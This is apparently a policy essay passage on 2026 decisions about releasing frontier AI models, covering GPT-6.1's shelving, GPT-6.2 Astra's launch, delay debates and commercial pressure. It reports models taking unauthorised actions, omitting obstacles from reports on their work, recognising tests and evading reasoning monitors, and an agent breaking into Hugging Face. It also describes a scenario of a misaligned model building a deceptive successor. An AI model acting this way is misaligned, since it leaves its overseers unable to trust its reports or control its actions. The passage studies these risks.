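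Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that this persistence came with more unauthorised behaviour. Judging a trial by the number of completed tasks could have repeated the mistake of 2025, because an agent that ignores restrictions may complete more tasks. Customers might also have praised the model until it took an action they could not undo.

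OpenAI's decision is good evidence that it will sometimes block a launch over behaviour, as it had promised after GPT-4o. It announced the decision just before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Finding the fault did not require outside users, and OpenAI was right to keep them away from a model with a known fault of this kind.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra

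OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Subscribers to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans got access at launch, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI limited what the model would do more than who could use it. It tightened the default restrictions on cybersecurity, and accepted that this would obstruct some legitimate research and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

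OpenAI had reason to be stricter with GPT-6.2 Astra. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, the model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

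In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out obstacles when it reported on its work. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests it refuses.

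The omitted obstacles are awkward for OpenAI because it had recently shelved GPT-6.1 partly for communicating poorly about completed work. The new model may have been much better at this than GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show that. Either way, OpenAI released a model that was worse at it than the public one. That can be reasonable if the omissions are minor and the model stays within its permissions, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing how many omissions OpenAI was prepared to accept.

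By 2 December, after the launch, AISI had published further evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but at a median cost of $429, compared with $168 for the new model. Vishal Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that a set-up error had started both models further inside the network than AISI intended. The results don't show that OpenAI should have held the model back, since its safeguards are supposed to stop such attacks. But a developer can use outside tests to decide whether to release a model only if it waits for the results.

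### The dispute over holding back

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post from the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It disputes the assumption, which underlies the case for caution, that waiting is safe.

When models help to build their successors, a test just before release comes too late. If a company uses a misaligned model for AI research, the model may pass its aims on to the next one. By the time the company considers a release, the successor may be able to appear safe in tests, and competition will favour releasing it. In *AI 2027*, an AI system builds a misaligned successor in late 2027 and leaders soon defer to it, although the catastrophe doesn't follow until 2030.

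On this view, delay also does harm. The longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the less the public and most officials know about what AI can do, and the more power the few people with access have. Outsiders lose the chance to use the model for defence and safety research. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the author complained that it was still unavailable to the public four months later.

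Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues almost the opposite, that companies should keep developing models at full speed and slow down only their release, much as drug companies experiment freely in the laboratory but test a drug before selling it. The comparison works badly for agents because, unlike experimental drugs, they can get out of the laboratory, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the break-in was more like a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

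A better reply to the AI Futures argument is that a wide release can have irreversible effects, such as attacks and rival models trained on the released model's answers. The AI Futures piece accepts much of this. It says that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, and that faster AI research by competitors is perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing a model. But large jumps between public models are dangerous too, because people have had less practice with the intermediate models.

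The two sides are partly discussing different models and different delays. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, irreversible harm may come soon after release, so the case for waiting is strong. Restricting customer access does little if a model's main danger is that it speeds up secret AI research. A two-week delay also leaves outsiders only slightly less informed, whereas a six-month one could cover a whole generation of models.

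Anthropic has proposed limiting internal use as well. Barkha Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to wait 60 to 90 days for major advances. A waiting period addresses the AI Futures concern more directly than a restricted release does, although 14 days is short and Anthropic is enforcing the rule on itself.

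#### Access for researchers and officials

A developer can also give researchers and officials access to an unreleased model while withholding it from the public. These users can look for faults, check the company's claims and prepare for the model's effects, with less risk of misuse than in a full release. METR has objected that companies developing powerful models in secret impose risks on people who don't know about those risks and haven't agreed to them. With selective access, at least some people outside the company know about the model.

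The AI Futures author thinks selective access brings only a small part of the benefit of a full release, which reveals more about what a model can do and makes many more people aware of it. That is probably right about awareness but less convincing about dangerous capabilities, which a few specialists with good access may measure better than millions of ordinary users. How much selective access helps everyone else depends on whether those specialists are allowed to publish what they find, and the evaluators working inside OpenAI can do so only within limits.

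Selective access can also concentrate power. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that restrictions often begin as hasty decisions, and that some usually remain after companies and officials partly reverse them. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that frontier AI has to spread quickly through the economy to be of much use. He opposes both a licensing agency and a complete lack of rules.

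These objections are a reason to put an end date on every restriction. A developer or government that wants to extend one should have to name the unfinished repair or failed test that justifies doing so. Otherwise, the people who already have access gain from the delay and have little reason to end it.

### Commercial pressure

A developer that holds back a finished model loses money and customers while its competitors keep releasing theirs. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The timing doesn't prove that competition affected the safety decision. OpenAI showed that it can resist such pressure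 when it shelved GPT-6.1, but a company will find it harder to shelve a second model right after the first.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's rules explicitly allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't increase the overall risk. This makes some sense because withholding a capability achieves less once everybody can get it elsewhere. But the least careful company can then lower the standard for the others, and each company judges for itself whether the overall risk has grown.

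The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now say that voluntary restraint puts a company at too great a competitive disadvantage to be relied on. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He wants regulators to be able to block internal training and use as well as releases. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

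OpenAI proposed on 30 November that the first common threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Thirteen days earlier, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. Astra might still meet the threshold, because developers may be able to monitor a model reliably even if it is harder to monitor than its predecessor. A common standard would have to specify how much harder monitoring can become, and companies would have to agree on that limit before they knew whose next model would exceed it.
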